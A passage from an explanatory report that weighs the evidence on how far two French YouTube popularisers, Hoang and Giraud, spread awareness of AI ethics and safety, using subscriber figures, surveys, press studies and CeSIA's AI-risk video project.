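They also favor different approaches to AI safety. Hoang wants to control what goes into a system by collecting human judgments that are hard to manipulate. Giraud is interested in research into the inner workings of trained models, which might let people detect and limit lying. Each approach covers a weakness in the other, since a model can learn the wrong lesson from good data, and people can't determine whose values a model ought to have just by inspecting it.

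Neither host seems to have answered the other directly, in print or on video. Hoang compares recommendation systems with chatbots in his 2026 article without mentioning Giraud. Anselin names the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia as opponents in Giraud's book. Julia claimed in the title of one of his own books that artificial intelligence doesn't exist.

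## What is known about the audience

Hoang and Giraud very likely introduced some French speakers to AI ethics and safety, but it's impossible to say how many. Most of the available figures are for Hoang's own channel, which also covers mathematics and physics. The figures don't separate what the two men achieved together from what each would have achieved alone.

### Subscribers, views and ratings

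The highest subscriber count for Science4All comes from *Le Futurologue*, a podcast that interviewed Hoang. Its guest profile, reproduced on MyPodcastData, gives the channel 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. The profile is undated but mentions Hoang's company Calicarpa, so it must date from 2023 or later. Polytechnique Insights gives "220k+" subscribers in its undated biography, and Hoang gives a round 200,000 in the profile of *Science4All (english)*, his English-language channel. Both texts mention Tournesol, so they date from 2021 or later.

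On his biographical page, Hoang mentions a much smaller audience for the Science4All website, 400 visits a day, or 146,000 a year, probably in about 2015. YouTube evidently gave him a far larger public than his articles had. Blanchard (2025), in *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube*, notes that few French science channels have more than a million subscribers, which makes 240,000 respectable for the genre.

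Published profiles of Giraud don't seem to include a comparable figure for Monsieur Phi. Anselin writes that the general public knows Giraud by that name, which suggests a sizeable following. A count for Axiome's YouTube channel is also missing, and Rephonic shows the podcast's listener and download data only to paying customers. YouTube shows a channel's current subscriber total, but that can't be used to work out how many people followed it in 2018.

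Rephonic shows Axiome's ratings for free. In June 2026 the podcast had 58 ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 5. Even allowing for rounding, at most two people can have given it one star. But people who rate a podcast are often those who like it, and 58 ratings is few for a show that had been running for nine years. The directory also has five short written reviews, four from about 2018 and one from about 2020. All five reviewers gave the top mark, and none mentioned AI. In the most informative review, the listener called the hosts "deux excellents penseurs et vulgarisateurs" (two excellent thinkers and popularisers).

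### What the counts leave out

Blanchard treats views as evidence that an audience came into contact with some knowledge. He notes that one French science channel, Science Étonnante, had about 6.2 million views in 2022, while the public body that runs two of Paris's science museums had 2.1 million visits. He adds that the comparison proves little by itself, because a museum visit usually lasts hours and a view may last a minute.

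Adding up subscribers also counts some people twice. Two channels with 200,000 subscribers each would reach 400,000 people if nobody followed both, but only 200,000 if everybody did. A large overlap could mean that Hoang and Giraud sent each other many viewers, or that the same people already followed both and the collaboration reached hardly anyone new. Knowing when people started following each channel would help distinguish these explanations.

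The best data on how young French people find and use science videos come from a survey of 1,000 people aged 15 to 25, run by the polling company Ipsos in autumn 2019. Among those who watched science videos, 26% had discovered channels through an online personality and 46% through recommendations on YouTube's home page (de Leusse-Le Guillou, Perronnet and colleagues, 2020, *Les 15-25 ans et les YouTubers scientifiques*). Recommendations of the kind Hoang gave Giraud therefore bring in viewers, but the higher figure for the home page fits Hoang's view of how much the algorithm matters.

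Ipsos asked about twelve science channels by name, but not Science4All or Monsieur Phi, so the survey didn't measure how well known the two hosts were. The results do suggest that the hosts were working in formats with limited appeal. More than half of the science-video viewers usually watched videos of under ten minutes, and only 9% usually watched videos of half an hour or more. Waag puts Science4All's videos at 20 to 40 minutes each. Eight percent of the viewers regularly watched recorded lectures, which is apparently the format of Giraud's talk on superintelligence. Someone who finishes a long video may learn more from it than from a short one, but checking this would require data on viewing time, which normally only the channels' owners and YouTube have.

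Of the science-video viewers, 16% said they had often changed their opinion after watching a science YouTuber, compared with 12% for YouTubers in general. This is mildly encouraging, although people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the question covered every scientific subject from health to astronomy. Another 15% often went on to read a book or article about the subject, so Hoang's long reading lists probably had some readers.

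### Testimony and outside uses

The most direct evidence of influence would be people saying that Hoang or Giraud got them interested in AI ethics or safety. There is no clear example from a teacher, researcher, journalist or safety group. This is only weak evidence against an influence, because people rarely write down where they first heard of a subject, and those who do may only mention it in a comment under a video. Someone who systematically read the comments on Hoang's AI series and Giraud's lecture might well find some examples.

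There are, however, a few examples of other people using their work. Waag's guide recommends Science4All for learning how platform algorithms work and describes it as more technically ambitious than most French-language content on AI. It rates the channel "advanced" and says some confidence in maths helps. It also says viewers will be able to explain to a worried parent how people become radicalised online, so the guide seems to be for teachers or others who advise families. If they use it, Hoang's explanations reach people who never watch his videos and aren't included in any count. The guide is undated and doesn't show whether anyone has followed its advice.

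Giraud's work has reached at least one person with a large audience, Lev Fraenckel, a philosopher who makes videos as Serial Thinker. Fraenckel had 55,000 followers on YouTube and 322,000 on TikTok at the time of Gilbert's *Serial Thinker Interview*, which dates from 2025 or later. He had marked a philosophy essay written by an AI in an experiment with Raphaël Enthoven, one of the opponents in Giraud's book. Enthoven concluded that AI could never do such work. Fraenckel disagrees, and says Giraud's analysis of the experiment showed that AI can come up with better philosophical problems than some teachers or students.

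This hardly counts as an introduction to AI safety. Fraenckel was already part of the experiment that Giraud analysed, and on machine consciousness he says he would rather read Searle, David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. The argument is about what AI can do, with no mention of its dangers. It also draws on Giraud's solo work, just as Waag recommends Hoang's solo work in the guide.

*Le Futurologue* interviewed Hoang at least twice, once on recommendation AI and once on polarisation, conspiracy theories and Bitcoin. Its profile lists him as a member of the data and AI ethics committee at Orange, the French telecoms company. His place there could matter more than a hundred thousand views if the company listens to the committee's advice, but it's hard to know from outside whether it does.

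Blanchard's study of 176 French newspaper and magazine articles is the closest thing to systematic evidence on press coverage. The articles were published between March 2016 and April 2022 and mentioned any of 14 science channels or their makers. The channels included Science4All but not Monsieur Phi. Journalists treated the video-makers as experts in 54 of the articles and made them the main subject in 17. Blanchard argues that this coverage gave legitimacy to the video-makers, including some who worked outside universities.

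He gives the number of articles for each channel but identifies the channels only by number, so Science4All could have had anywhere from 0 to 38 articles. Even a high count would show little about viewers. The articles stressed the videos' good effects on learning and awareness, but a journalist's belief that a video has taught people something does not measure what they learned.

### CeSIA and the video with 4 million views

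One French video on AI risks has clearly reached a mass audience, and neither Hoang nor Giraud made it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, described its part in making it in a funding request, probably from 2025. It wanted $18,000 to $36,000 to pay someone to advise more YouTubers for three to six months, so it had a reason to present its results favourably.

According to the request, CeSIA's staff spent about 20 hours advising the YouTuber Ego. They checked facts, suggested angles, refined the arguments and steered the video away from a message so gloomy that viewers might feel paralysed. The video passed 4 million views in its first months. CeSIA also spent about 10 hours advising another YouTuber, IA Mania, on a video that got 25,000 views. Ego's video got about 160 times as many views, and CeSIA acknowledges that luck may have played a part.

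A comment below the request contains the kind of testimony that is missing for Hoang and Giraud. In it, Clément Dumas writes that Ego's video made AI safety "much more mainstream in France". Members of his family asked him about it, and many students at a talk he gave on AI safety at his university had seen the video and already knew the basics of alignment. He was writing in support of the project, and his family and audience aren't a random sample of the country, but his account is better evidence than general praise because he describes specific events.

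CeSIA doesn't name Hoang or Giraud in the request. It complains of a shortage of accessible, high-quality material on AI risks and lists a few exceptions, such as Robert Miles's videos and the channel Kurzgesagt, which it says generally reach isolated and already convinced audiences. CeSIA was writing in English and may have chosen examples that international donors would recognise. Describing a gap that its project could fill also helped its case. A less likely explanation is that Hoang's years of videos had made little impression even on French safety advocates.

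Science4All's profile lists 19 million views for the whole channel, about five times Ego's 4 million. If a fifth of Hoang's views were for videos on AI, his total on the subject would be 3.8 million, nearly the same as Ego's. But the number of people could be very different. Hoang's AI series had at least 26 episodes, so fewer than 150,000 people watching all of them could account for 3.8 million views. Those people would have had something close to a course on AI, whereas most of Ego's viewers probably saw one video on it, so we can't tell from total views which did more for public understanding.

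CeSIA's own plans for judging its work would also not show whether viewers understood AI risks any better after watching. It expected to spend about one cent per view, and it intended to track media mentions, analyse comments and compare different styles of video, which would show which videos attract attention.

### How to measure the effect

To find out, researchers would have to question viewers before and after they watched, and question similar people who didn't watch. They would need the second group because public awareness of AI has risen so much anyway. Suppose 20% of Hoang's viewers could explain the alignment problem before they saw his series, and 50% could a year later. If the share among similar people who hadn't seen it rose from 20% to 45% in the same year, because ChatGPT had come out and AI was constantly in the news, the series would account for only 5 points of the viewers'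 30-point gain. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group.

It's hard to find people who really are similar. Anyone who chooses a half-hour video on AI is probably more curious about the subject than someone who doesn't, and would have learned more in any case. The best solution is to decide at random who watches, as in the experiment on X that Hoang cites. Researchers could show some people a video by one host, others a joint episode on the same subject, and the rest something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the conversation format helped people learn.

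The collaboration's main effect may have been to bring each host's followers to the other's videos. Even this experiment would miss that effect, because it chooses what people watch and so can't show what they would have found by themselves. The simplest way to find out would be to ask each channel's subscribers how they discovered it.

No study like this seems to exist for Axiome or for either host. Ipsos questioned people only once and had no comparison group. Lecture Jeunesse (2025), the reading charity that commissioned the survey, also interviewed 14 video-makers and 25 teenagers aged 15 to 18. It asked the teenagers how they responded to science videos. Such interviews can reveal how a video changed someone's thinking, but 25 people are too few to show how often this happens. It's also too late to question Axiome's first listeners before they heard it. A new experiment could play the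 old episodes to new listeners, but most of them would already have heard of ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2017.
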